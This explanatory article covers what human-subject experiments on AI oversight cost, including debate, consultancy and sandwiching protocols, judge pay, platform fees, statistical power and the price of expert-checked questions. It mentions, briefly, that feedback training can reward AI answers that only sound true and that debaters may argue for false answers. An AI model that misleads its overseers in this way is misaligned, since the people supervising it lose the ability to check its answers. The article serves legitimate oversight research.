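# Cost per judgment and budgeting in human-subject experiments on AI oversight

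## What oversight experiments measure and why each data point costs money

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where people cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as the problem of correctly rewarding behavior that humans cannot efficiently judge. The usual remedy is to give the human supervisor help, for instance a second AI system that argues against the first. Oversight experiments test whether a given kind of help works. Researchers ask people questions they could not settle alone, give them the help under study, and count how often they pick the right answer. Each decision is a judgment, the person who makes it is the judge, and the procedure that helps the judge is the protocol.

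Researchers pay the judges and most of the people who prepare material for them, so the budget limits how many judgments they can collect and therefore what they can learn.

### One judgment from start to finish

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University asked judges questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. In one story, *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. Answer A was that he wanted the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge had no evidence for either answer at first, so began by giving each a 50% probability.

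Two debaters who had read the story then argued, one for each answer. Each could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge could rely on it. In the opening statements, debater B quoted a line in which Pashkov favors "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge gave B a 70% chance of being right, having misread debater A's evidence as not mentioning arms at all, and admitted the mistake a round later. A second exchange moved the judge to 60% for A. Debater A then quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice taken from the Cubans, and the judge went to 99% for A and ended the debate. This matched the answer key, so the judgment counted as correct.

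Another judge got the same question under a different protocol, with a single adviser assigned to argue for B. Over eleven speeches, the adviser kept returning to the line about a disturbance and never quoted the passage about the car. The judge finished 60% confident in B, the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked these transcripts, so the pair illustrates how the two protocols can produce different results but isn't evidence of how often they do.

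That one entry of "correct" required a good deal of paid work. The debaters had to read the story before they could argue about it, and the stories averaged 27,700 characters. The judge earned an hourly wage whatever the verdict. The question came from QuALITY, an existing set of reading comprehension questions that paid readers had already tested. The researchers used only the hard ones, which most readers with 45 seconds of access to the story had missed and all readers with unlimited time had answered correctly.

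A debate reveals parts of the plot, so the researchers let each participant judge only one question per story. Another judgment from the same person required a different story that somebody else had read. Judges also lost a little of their score for each extra round, because with unlimited rounds the debaters could end up revealing the whole text. The experiment therefore measures accuracy within a limited amount of a judge's time.

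### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Oversight matters most when nobody knows the right answer, but researchers need a known answer to score a judge. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the result at the end. In the standard example, a group of people with no clinical training try to get a model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

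Experts are expensive, and Bowman and colleagues avoided needing them in their own trial by using exam and reading questions that already had answer keys. The New York experiment is a variant in which the debaters count as the experts because they have the text and the judge does not, however well educated the judge is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described such reading tasks as a common proxy, because repeatable settings for true sandwiching are hard to find. The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts steer a model through planning a website and compared the resulting document with a reference set of requirements. To run this at scale, they replaced most of the people with a simulated user and a model judge, which suggests that human participants are expensive.

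Sandwiching specifies who knows what in an experiment, but not how the judge gets help. The two protocols in the Pashkov example are the forms of help that researchers compare most often.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable debaters argue for opposing answers before the judge. The hope is that each will refute the other's false claims, so that honest argument wins as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, that method rewards answers that merely sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that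 an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge.

Judges choosing between two answers would be right 50% of the time by guessing.
Doing better than that in a debate does not show that the debate helped, because anyone who has read a few genuine quotations from the story should beat chance. In the New York study, judges did so under every protocol, including consultancy. A study of debate alone would therefore have reported a success without showing that the second debater contributed anything. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates that contribution, and the researchers doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges saw the same amount of argument per round under both protocols.

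Some studies add a further condition in which judges get no help, and each added condition requires its own judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that such a condition is meant to catch judges who already know the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with both consultancy and the answer alone.

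Another argument for comparing protocols predates consultancy. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) doubted that an absolute result, such as a form of debate finding the truth with 90% confidence, would carry over from simple tasks to advanced AI systems. They thought a relative result, such as one form of debate being reliably better than another, was more likely to carry over.

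### Why the judges are people

That essay sets out the historical case for paying people to take part at all. Debate trains AI systems to convince a human judge, so what the systems learn depends on what convinces people. Debate extends the reach of judges who can follow and check arguments they could never have produced, but it makes matters worse when judges reward debaters for confirming their prejudices. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. They called this only an intuition and said that nobody knew which side of the threshold people are on. They argued that no advance in machine learning would answer that question, so somebody had to run experiments with people.

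In 2019 no AI system could hold a debate in natural language, and the essay proposed using people as both debaters and the judge. Language models can now replace the debaters. Replacing the judge is harder, because the aim is to learn how well people judge, and a model may respond differently to the same arguments. The recent study on humans and weaker AI models had both judge debates on scientific and technological discoveries, and found that the people corrected their judgments while the weaker models did not. It covered only ten discoveries, which is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to check a model judge against people before trusting it.

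Irving and Askell called people "slow and expensive" relative to computers. They warned that experts who can debate may be hard to find, and that experts who can lie well may be harder to find, since most have trained only in telling the truth. They suggested spending more money, counting knowledge of soccer or cricket as expertise, or making the experiments interesting enough to attract volunteers. Debaters also need practice before a study can show anything about judges, because an honest debater's win over a clumsy liar proves little, and a change of task may mean finding or training debaters again. In an informal trial at OpenAI, where Irving and Askell worked, they capped a debate at 3,000 words so that judging it would take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. An earlier debate, in which debaters could take back their moves, had taken many hours.

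The essay also gives a much larger figure for the human feedback needed to train a very advanced AI system. Irving and Askell could not rule out a need for thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. No single experiment comes near that scale. At an assumed 15 minutes each, one million interactions would take 250,000 working hours. The New York team, by comparison, collected 413 debates and consultancies, and needed nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

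### Why a few judgments give a noisy answer

Suppose a protocol is useless, so that every judge is in effect flipping a fair coin. On average, the judges will get 10 of 20 judgments right, but they have about a one in four chance of getting 12 or more right, which is an accuracy of at least 60%. With 100 judgments, the chance of reaching 60% drops to about 3%.

The **standard error** is the typical distance between the accuracy a study measures and the accuracy it would find with unlimited judgments. For a fair coin, it equals 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of flips, which gives 11 points for 20 flips, 5 for 100 and 2.5 for 400. To halve the error, a researcher has to buy four times as many judgments.

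A **confidence interval** is a range around the measured value, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For 60 heads in 100 flips, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result is compatible with both a roughly fair coin and a heavily biased one.

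The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. In 100 flips, a fair coin lands at least ten heads away from 50, in either direction, about 5.7% of the time, so 60 heads has a p-value of 0.057. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so 60 heads narrowly misses the threshold. Michael and colleagues reported p = 0.04 for the gap between debate and consultancy, meaning that if the two protocols worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about 4 of 100 such experiments. Because this calculation assumes that debate has no advantage, it cannot give the probability that the assumption is true, though people often misread p = 0.04 as a 4% probability of exactly that.

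**Power** is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 20 flips would yield a significant result only about one time in eight, and 100 flips a little less than half the time. It takes about 200 flips to reach roughly 80% power, the usual target. A study with low power will probably miss the effect, and the judges must still be paid.

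Real experiments need more judgments than these coin-flip figures suggest, because both protocols in a comparison have their own standard error, and judgments that share a judge or a question are less independent than coin flips.

### Four claims on one budget

Researchers often choose to collect few judgments, even though more judgments are the most obvious thing to spend money on. Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each of two tasks and had them answer 100 questions per condition, putting quality ahead of quantity.

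One reason is that participants' skill changes what the experiment measures. The New York team recruited twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team. The study found that debate outperformed consultancy with these human debaters, but found no difference with GPT-4, a much weaker debater. A cheaper study with poor debaters could have collected many more judgments and missed the effect. Participants can also be too skilled for the model to help them. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, one participant did so well alone that the model could add little. The researchers dropped both participants from the results, and with them a fifth of the human answers they had paid for (arithmetic).

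Question difficulty also raises the cost of each data point. If the truth is obvious, the honest side wins however bad the judge is, and researchers learn nothing. Harder questions require more knowledgeable debaters and an answer key that someone competent has checked. Irving and Askell noted that requiring questions to be "not too easy" conflicts with requiring them to be "not too hard", and that both requirements make it difficult to find many questions.

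Finally, the number of protocols affects how many judgments a study needs. The 413 sessions in New York covered human and AI versions of both debate and consultancy, which left between 76 and 154 for each. If a study has 400 judgments and accuracies near 50%, the standard error for each protocol is about 3.5 percentage points when the judgments are split evenly between two protocols and about 5 points when they are split among four (own calculation). The researcher would have to buy another 400 judgments to bring the standard error for four protocols back down to 3.5 points.

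## From an hourly wage to the price of one usable judgment

If judges took ten minutes each and earned $18 an hour, their time for another 400 judgments would cost $1,200. The researcher would end up paying considerably more. A recruitment platform adds its fee, some judgments turn out to be unusable, and somebody has to find suitable judges and prepare what they read. For one usable judgment, meaning one that survives exclusions such as failed comprehension checks, the cost is:

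cost = (w × m / 60 + b) × (1 + f) / k + s + d

- w is the judge's hourly pay and m the number of paid minutes per judgment.
- b is the average bonus.
- f is the platform's fee as a share of pay.
- k is the share of judgments that the researcher keeps.
- s is the judgment's share of one-off costs, which are screening, training and question preparation.
- d is the cost of the arguments, either the debaters' time or the calls to a model.

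Dividing by k spreads the cost of discarded judgments over the usable ones. If a researcher pays for 100 judgments and keeps 80, each usable judgment costs 1.25 times as much as a paid one. The one-off costs in s are already spread over usable judgments, so they should not be divided by k. Whether to divide d by k depends on the design. If judges read a prepared transcript, d stays the same, because another judge can read the transcript after one is excluded. If the debate takes place live, the researcher loses the debate along with the judgment, so d has to be divided by k as well.

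### Pay and platform fees

Many researchers find judges on Prolific, a website for paid studies. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) puts current pay there at about $12 to $15 an hour. Two debate studies paid more. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports offering the equivalent of $18 an hour, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports about $16 an hour for its screening survey.

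These hourly rates are approximate because the researchers paid a flat sum per task, so the actual rate depends on how long people take. Rahman and colleagues paid 650 people a total of $1,480, or $2.28 each. At the median time of 9.5 minutes, that works out to about $14.40 an hour, not $16. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), a study of whether AI agents obey websites' rules against automated copying, shows a similar gap. It isn't an oversight experiment, but its human comparison group gives another recent price. Each of 180 people received $9.00 for 15 decisions, reported as $12 an hour, but they took 20 to 40 minutes and so earned between $13.50 and $27 an hour. The flat sum is the number to use in a budget, because if the task takes longer than expected, participants' hourly pay falls and the researcher's bill stays the same, unless the researcher tops up the payment.

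The ethics code of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires researchers to pay at least the minimum wage of the country where they collect the data. The US federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, well below all of these rates.

Rahman and colleagues also published their platform fee. They paid Prolific $493.33 under its academic plan, on top of the $1,480 for participants. The fee was 33.3% of participant pay but 25% of the total bill, and the two percentages are easy to mix up. At this rate, a total budget of $10,000 covers $7,500 in participant pay, while paying participants $10,000 requires a budget of $13,333.

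A budget can also leave out the platform fee altogether, as Zaghouani's does for a proposed experiment on group discussions run with the help of a language model. It allows $9,000 to $11,250 to pay 750 people for an hour each, $200 to $400 for model calls and $2,000 to $3,000 for human facilitators, for a total of roughly $11,000 to $15,000. A platform fee of 33.3% would add $3,000 to $3,750, about a quarter of that total. The budget also covers only the 750 people the design requires, with no allowance for exclusions. If the study lost participants at the same rate as Liu and colleagues' study, it would have to recruit about 813 people to keep 750.

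### One judgment per person

Liu and colleagues' experiment on whether manipulative rhetoric sways judges is the simpler of the two debate studies to price, because each participant judged a single debate. Participants read an AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. They received $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus $0.50 if they picked the real culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 31 for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. That left 369, so k is 0.92.

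Base pay alone therefore comes to $4.50 / 0.9225, or $4.88 per usable judgment, assuming that the excluded people received it too. The bonus adds a little. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Since the researchers balanced the speaking order, about 52% of judges should have earned the bonus, for an average of 26 cents. The main text of the paper gives no platform fee, so the next step borrows the 33.3% that Rahman and colleagues paid:

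($4.50 + $0.26) × 1.333 / 0.9225 = $6.88

That is about 50% more than the $4.50 each participant was offered. Most of the difference comes from the fee, which adds $1.72 per usable judgment. Keeping every submission would have lowered the price only to $6.35. Exclusions at this rate are a minor expense, but they would be a major one in a study that discarded a third or half of its data.

Each participant made one judgment in the 15 paid minutes, which also covered several other tasks. Participants first filled in a background questionnaire, read instructions, took a comprehension check and practised on a trial round. They then read the six turns of the debate in order, with a minimum viewing time for each, and gave their verdict. Afterwards, they answered questions about the story and about any bias they had noticed.

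A second debate per person would have spread the preparation over two judgments. If we assume the debate itself took 8 of the 15 minutes, a second one would add $2.40 at the same hourly rate, and base pay would drop from $4.50 to $3.45 per judgment before exclusions. Imperial and colleagues went much further, collecting 15 decisions per person at 60 cents each. The real saving is smaller than these prices suggest, because several judgments from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. A researcher who compares designs only by price per judgment will therefore tend to favor those that take too many judgments from too few people.

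### Judges who are hard to find

Rahman and colleagues needed people with firm beliefs about COVID-19, half of them in line with the scientific mainstream and half skeptical of it. They used Prolific's filters for vaccine attitudes, English and US residency, and found 39,736 eligible people. They paid 650 of these to complete a detailed survey, shortlisted 158 and ended up with 68 qualified judges.

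The survey cost $1,973.33 with fees, or $3.04 per person screened. Only about one in ten qualified, so each qualified judge cost $29. Because judges returned for repeat sessions, they completed 896 usable sessions, about 13 per qualified judge, and the screening cost works out to $2.20 per session.

The sessions themselves took about 11 minutes each. Rahman and colleagues don't state the pay for them alongside the screening costs, so any price for a whole judgment depends on an assumption about pay. If the sessions paid $16 an hour and carried the same fee, each cost $3.91, or $6.11 with screening. At $12 an hour, the total would be $5.14. Both totals leave out sessions the researchers removed as incomplete or suspiciously short. If the researchers paid for those sessions and removed the same share as in the detective study, the total at $16 an hour rises to $6.44.

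Judgments in the two studies probably cost similar amounts, between $5 and $7 each, but the price of additional judgments would differ greatly. Liu and colleagues could recruit more people at roughly the same price. For Rahman and colleagues, at the assumed $16 an hour, an extra $1,000 would buy about 256 more sessions with judges who have already qualified, but only about 30 if each session needed a newly screened judge.

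The screening cost also excludes staff time. The researchers reviewed all submissions by hand before approving payment. At an assumed two minutes per survey, reviewing 650 surveys would take one researcher almost 22 hours.

### Preparing questions and arguments

None of the debate studies in this section needed questions written from scratch. Liu and colleagues used four existing detective stories, and Rahman and colleagues filtered a collection of fact-checked claims down to 121, first with a language model and then by hand. Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY. Researchers who need new questions have to pay for them, and the cost this adds to each judgment depends on how often they reuse each question.

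Suppose, for illustration, that preparing one question costs $50, though questions that only an expert can write cost more. Liu and colleagues collected about 92 usable judgments per story, so preparation would add 54 cents to each judgment. The COVID-19 study had 7.4 sessions per claim, so preparation would add $6.75 to each session, more than the estimated cost of the session itself. Michael and colleagues averaged 1.45 human debates per question, so preparation would add about $34 to each debate. Reusing questions saves money, but a result from four stories may reflect something peculiar to those stories.

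When researchers prepare the arguments in advance, that cost is also divided among the usable judgments. Liu and colleagues generated 68 debates, had 20 people read each of the four unmanipulated ones, and planned five readers for each of the others. They used models to check every debate and regenerated those that failed. Assuming each finished debate cost $5 in model calls, the whole set would have added $340, or 92 cents per usable judgment.

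In a live debate, the model responds to a particular judge, so every session needs its own calls. The GPT-4 debates in New York had two debaters and lasted 3.8 rounds on average, so each debate took about eight calls. Each call contained the story, the debate so far and two example debates with their own stories, for a total of roughly 20,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. One debate therefore used about 150,000 input tokens, which would cost 75 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million. OpenAI gave the team credits, so this expense may not have appeared in its accounts.

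Zaghouani's figures for the cost of model calls differ widely. The budget is $200 to $400 for 750 people, or 27 to 53 cents each, while a table in the same paper estimates $8 for 500 people, or less than 2 cents each. Even the higher figure is small next to $12 to $15 in pay, so with text models at these prices, the judge's time is the larger expense.

### The price of a debate between people

With human debaters, each judgment takes the work of three people. Michael and colleagues report neither the hourly rate nor the hours worked, but they describe the procedure in enough detail for a rough estimate. The estimate below uses assumed working speeds and an assumed wage of $20 an hour for all three people.

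A debater reading 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes for a story of average length, about 5,000 words, so two debaters need 40 minutes in total. The researchers had the same two or three people read a story and then argue about several questions on it, which spread the reading time over several debates. With an average of 2.9 human debates per story, the reading comes to 14 paid minutes per debate.

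Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. The estimated time is ten minutes for a debater to find quotations and write a speech, and five minutes for the judge to read both speeches and reply. Both debaters and the judge then filled in a feedback form, estimated at five minutes each.

The largest unknown is waiting time. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, but after that debater B could start only when debater A had finished, and the judge had to wait for both. Participants could log in whenever they liked, and the researchers set aside hours each week so that turns would follow quickly. If all three people stayed for the whole debate on paid time with nothing else to do, they would together spend more time waiting than working.

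| Paid minutes per human debate (estimate) | No paid waiting | All waiting paid |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the story | 14 | 14 |
| Writing speeches | 54 | 54 |
| Judging | 14 | 14 |
| Feedback forms | 15 | 15 |
| Waiting | 0 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 202 |
| Cost at $20 an hour | $32 | $67 |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns, since participants could use a pause to read a story or take a turn in another debate. The cost depends as much on writing speed as on waiting time. If a speech took 20 minutes instead of 10, the range would rise to $50 to $111. Under the original assumptions, the study's 154 human debates would have cost about $5,000 to $10,000.

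If consultants wrote at the same speed as debaters, a consultancy would cost about $34 without paid waiting and $60 with it, almost the same as a debate, even though it needs only one adviser. Judges took longer to decide in consultancies, averaging 4.0 rounds, and consultants wrote longer speeches than individual debaters did. The savings from a shorter session roughly cover the second debater's wages. This may not hold for other tasks or for debates of fixed length, where a second debater only adds hours.

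If GPT-4 replaces the human debaters, the judge is the only person to pay. The judge spends 3.8 rounds of five minutes each on the debate and another five minutes on the form. That time costs $8, and the assumed cost of model calls brings the total to about $9. A judgment with human debaters costs roughly four to eight times as much, but debate beat consultancy in New York only when the debaters were human.

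These estimates leave out the cost of keeping a group of debaters in practice. The researchers held regular feedback sessions to discuss debates that had gone wrong. A one-hour meeting of all 19 participants would cost $380 in wages, or 92 cents for each of the 413 debates and consultancies. Six of the 19 were members of the research team, and a budget for participants may not include their salaries.

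### Published and estimated prices

The table below lists amounts calculated from published figures separately from estimates that need further assumptions. Zaghouani's figures are published but describe a plan, and they give a price per participant for an hour of discussion, not per judgment.

| Type of study | From published figures | Estimate | Assumptions behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
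| Short decisions, 15 per online participant (Imperial and colleagues) | $0.60, pay only | $0.80 | 33.3% fee |
| Prepared AI debate, one per online judge (Liu and colleagues) | $4.88, base pay only | $6.88 | 52% earn the bonus; 33.3% fee; debates cost nothing |
| Live AI debate or consultancy, screened online judges (Rahman and colleagues) | $2.20, screening only | $6.11 | $16 an hour; 33.3% fee; no paid exclusions; model calls cost nothing |
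| Live AI debate, employed judge (Michael and colleagues) | None | $9 | $20 an hour; 24 minutes; $0.75 for model calls |
| One-hour group discussion, planned (Zaghouani) | $15 to $20 | $19 to $25 | 33.3% fee |
| Consultancy with a human adviser (Michael and colleagues) | None | $34 to $60 | $20 an hour; assumed working speeds |
| Debate between people (Michael and colleagues) | None | $32 to $67 | $20 an hour; assumed working speeds |

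The gaps in the second column are typical of how researchers report spending. Rahman and colleagues itemize the screening to the cent but not the sessions, and Liu and colleagues give the pay and the exclusions but leave the reader to work out the total. The only itemized budget here for a whole experiment is Zaghouani's, and that study had not yet taken place.

Publishing rules give researchers little reason to report costs in more detail. Under the NeurIPS checklist, which Imperial and colleagues reproduce with their answers, researchers should report the computing power used for each experiment, an estimate of the total, and whether failed or preliminary runs used more. For human participants, they should report the instructions, screenshots and "details about compensation (if any)". An hourly rate can satisfy the compensation item, but the next team planning a similar study would still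 have to guess the fee, the exclusions and the hours.

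## What expertise costs and how hard questions shrink the sample

The prices so far apply to judges without special training and to questions that other people had already written and checked. A study of AI answers in chemistry, medicine or law often can't use either. One expert in the field has to write the questions and another has to confirm the answers, and both charge several times what an ordinary judge earns.

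### What experts earn

Job advertisements are the easiest place to find figures for expert pay, but they show what a company offers, and often give only the maximum. Fewer sources report what researchers actually paid, and the best-documented cases involve software engineers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects with and without AI tools (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, which works out to about $300 in pay per data point and $74,000 for the whole study.

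In August 2025, METR started a second study with 57 developers at $50 an hour, which produced more than 800 tasks. If those tasks also averaged two hours, pay came to about $80,000, roughly the same as in the first study, for more than three times as much data. METR (2026) nevertheless calls the result an unreliable signal. Developers had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number declined to take part on those terms. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks that rising expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay probably contributed. Cutting expert pay may therefore change both which experts take part and which tasks they submit.

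METR also hires engineers for its human baselines, in which skilled people attempt the same tasks as AI systems to provide a comparison score. Its job advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses based on the engineers' average time. For each hour of that average, everyone who succeeds gets an extra $50, and the fastest gets another $100. If three engineers succeed at a task in three, four and five hours, they earn $1,200 in base pay, $600 in success bonuses and a $400 speed bonus, so the comparison score for that one task costs $2,200.

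For other professions, the figures are mostly rates offered by companies that recruit experts to train and test AI models. Mercor advertises for physicians and engineers, among others, and gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* quotes more of its listings. The rate for computational genomics comes from a Mercor advertisement on a science job board. The only rate specific to lawyers comes from an unofficial copy of a Mercor advertisement, so it is the weakest figure in the table. The physics rate comes from Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, which recruits people with a master's degree or doctorate.

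| Field | Advertised hourly pay | Hourly pay that researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Science doctorates | $60 to $80 in biology (gadallon); $120 in computational genomics (Mercor); up to $50 in physics (Outlier) | About $100 for GPQA, discussed below |
| Software engineers | $70 to $110 (Mercor); $100 plus bonuses (METR) | $150 (Becker and colleagues); $50 (METR) |
| Physicians | $100 to $200 in emergency medicine (Mercor) | – |
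| Lawyers | $85 to $120 in corporate law (Mercor) | – |

The top of an advertised pay range is a poor guide to the average. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, found Mercor advertisements offering from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, while the company claimed an average of $86 on its website. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a general offer to academics, doctors, lawyers and others, pays $50 to $140. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers, including those doing simple labeling, at about $31 in early 2026.

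A researcher who hires through such a company also pays its margin. According to Sacra, an investment research site, contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If that share applied to a small research contract, the researcher would pay $143 to $167 an hour for an expert who earns $100. The fee would be 43% to 67% of the expert's pay, compared with the 33.3% that Rahman and colleagues paid Prolific for ordinary participants.

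### GPQA and the price of a checked question

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted questions that experts could answer but other clever people could not, even with a search engine. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34% after spending more than 30 minutes on each question with access to the web. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Oversight experiments need this gap in knowledge, and producing it took a lot of expert time.

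A specialist wrote a question with its answer and an explanation. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, and the writer revised the question. A third specialist then answered the revised version. Finally, three experts in other fields tried the question, to show that intelligence and a search engine were not enough to answer it.

The writer of a question can't check it alone, because they already believe the answer. Adding one expert isn't enough, because an expert who is right 65% of the time will disagree with a correct answer key 35% of the time. A single disagreement could therefore mean that the question is bad or that the expert is mistaken. If experts erred independently, two would both disagree with a correct key 12% of the time, and three would all disagree 4% of the time. In practice, experts tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so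 joint disagreement is probably more common than this, and a researcher learns less from each additional expert.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a study of what correct answers from AI models cost, puts the pay of GPQA's experts at about $100 an hour and the cost of having an expert solve one question at $58. The $58 is $100 an hour times 35 minutes, which is roughly how long the non-experts took, so it isn't based on the experts' own time and leaves out writing and revision. The fuller estimate below has to assume how long each step took. It uses 35 minutes for every attempt at an answer and $100 an hour for everyone.

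| Step | People | Assumed minutes each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question, answer and explanation | 1 | 60 | $100 |
| First expert check | 1 | 35 | $58 |
| Revision | 1 | 15 | $25 |
| Second expert check | 1 | 35 | $58 |
| Attempts by non-experts | 3 | 35 | $175 |
| Total | | | $417 |

If one question in five then proved unusable, each remaining question would cost about $520, and a set of 448 would cost about $233,000. If writing took three hours instead of one, each usable question would cost about $770. Hiring in cheaper labor markets would reduce these amounts. *Cost-of-Pass* lowers its own $58 figure to between $23 and $29 by using advertised freelance rates in India.

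The non-experts account for 42% of the $417, although they don't help confirm the answer. A researcher planning an oversight experiment could skip them and use the results of judges working without help to gauge how hard each question is. That would save $175 per question, but the researcher might discover only in the main study that some questions were too easy.

Some published sets cost far less to review. For *SciCUEval* (2025), a test of how well models understand scientific material, researchers with doctoral-level training checked 11,000 questions for $3,300, or 30 cents each. To earn $100 an hour at that rate, a reviewer would have to finish a question every 11 seconds. For *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026), a test of how AI systems choose scientific tools, students earned $10 for 20 questions and experts earned $15 for ten. The whole review cost $1,900 and left 900 questions, or about $2.11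 per question kept. In both projects, reviewers read a finished question and judged whether it was clear and tested what it was meant to test. This is useful, but a reviewer who can see the proposed answer may accept a plausible mistake that someone solving the question from scratch would catch.

### What $10,000 buys

Even when the questions already exist, harder ones reduce the sample because judges need longer to read the arguments and may need some education in the field. Suppose a judgment costs $5 on an easy question, about what it cost in the detective study, and $25 on a hard one. The $25 would cover, for example, 45 minutes at $25 an hour plus a platform fee of one third. A $10,000 budget then buys 2,000 judgments on easy questions or 400 on hard ones.

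The researcher wants to compare two protocols, with half of the judgments in each and an accuracy of around 75%. The minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference the study would detect with 80% power, is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. That is 5.4 percentage points with 2,000 judgments and 12.1 points with 400. On a fixed budget, a price five times as high makes the detectable difference about 2.2 times as large, because precision depends on the square root of the sample size. Getting back to 5.4 points with the hard questions would cost $50,000.

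| How the $10,000 is spent (own calculation) | Judgments | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, $5 per judgment | 2,000 | 5.4 points |
| Existing hard questions, $25 per judgment | 400 | 12.1 points |
| Ten new hard questions at $420 each, then $25 per judgment | 232 | 15.9 points |
| Existing hard questions, judges paid like GPQA's non-experts, $58 per judgment | 171 | 18.6 points |

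All four rows treat the judgments as independent, which flatters the third row most, since its 232 judgments concern only ten questions.

Michael and colleagues report that judges in the New York study were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human adviser. If the true gap were ten points, the study with 2,000 judgments would almost certainly detect it, while the one with 400 would miss it about three times in ten. Oversight researchers care more about hard questions than easy ones, so the less precise study may still be the better use of the budget, but only if a difference of 12 points or more is plausible.

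### When the answer key is wrong

The calculation above assumes that the researcher knows which answers are correct. This is less certain on hard questions, even after screening. Before testing models on questions with several correct options, *SATA-BENCH* (2025) hired three experienced annotators at $35 an hour or more. At least two of them examined each of the 1,650 questions left after earlier filtering. Following their review, *SATA-BENCH* removed 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for poor quality, almost 6% in all. Reviewers of *SciToolAgent-Evo* rejected about 14%.

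Errors in the key make a good protocol look worse than it is. If a question has two possible answers and the key marks the wrong one as correct, a judge who finds the truth counts as wrong, and a judge whom a false argument convinces counts as right. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and protocols help judges equally on those questions, the measured difference between two protocols is:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − 2e)

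If one answer key in ten is wrong, a true difference of ten points shrinks to a measured eight. Detecting eight points as reliably as ten takes about 56% more judgments, since (10/8)² = 1.56. A study that needed 400 judgments at $25 each would now need 625, which adds $5,625. If the study used 50 questions, one more expert check on each would cost about $2,900 at the GPQA rate. Checking is cheaper than collecting more judgments if it catches most of the errors, and it also prevents a bias that a larger sample would not remove.

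*UQ* (2025) tests language models on questions that nobody has solved. These have no answer key, so its developers built automatic validators to assess the answers. They report that a limited budget for expert grading forced them to develop the validators with smaller samples and with questions from other datasets, which may not resemble the unsolved ones.

### Scores with no room to differ

Even with a good answer key, a question can be useless for evaluating a protocol. In a **floor effect**, the question is so hard that judges guess whatever help they get, so they are right half the time under both debate and consultancy. In a **ceiling effect**, judges do so well that more help can barely improve their accuracy. If they are right 95% of the time with consultancy, debate can improve on that by at most five percentage points.

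Suppose debate beats consultancy by ten points on questions the judges can handle, but half of the questions are too hard for them and debate has no advantage there. The average difference falls to five points, and the researcher needs about four times as many judgments to detect it. A researcher who picked the hardest available questions to make the experiment realistic would need more judgments and pay more for each one.

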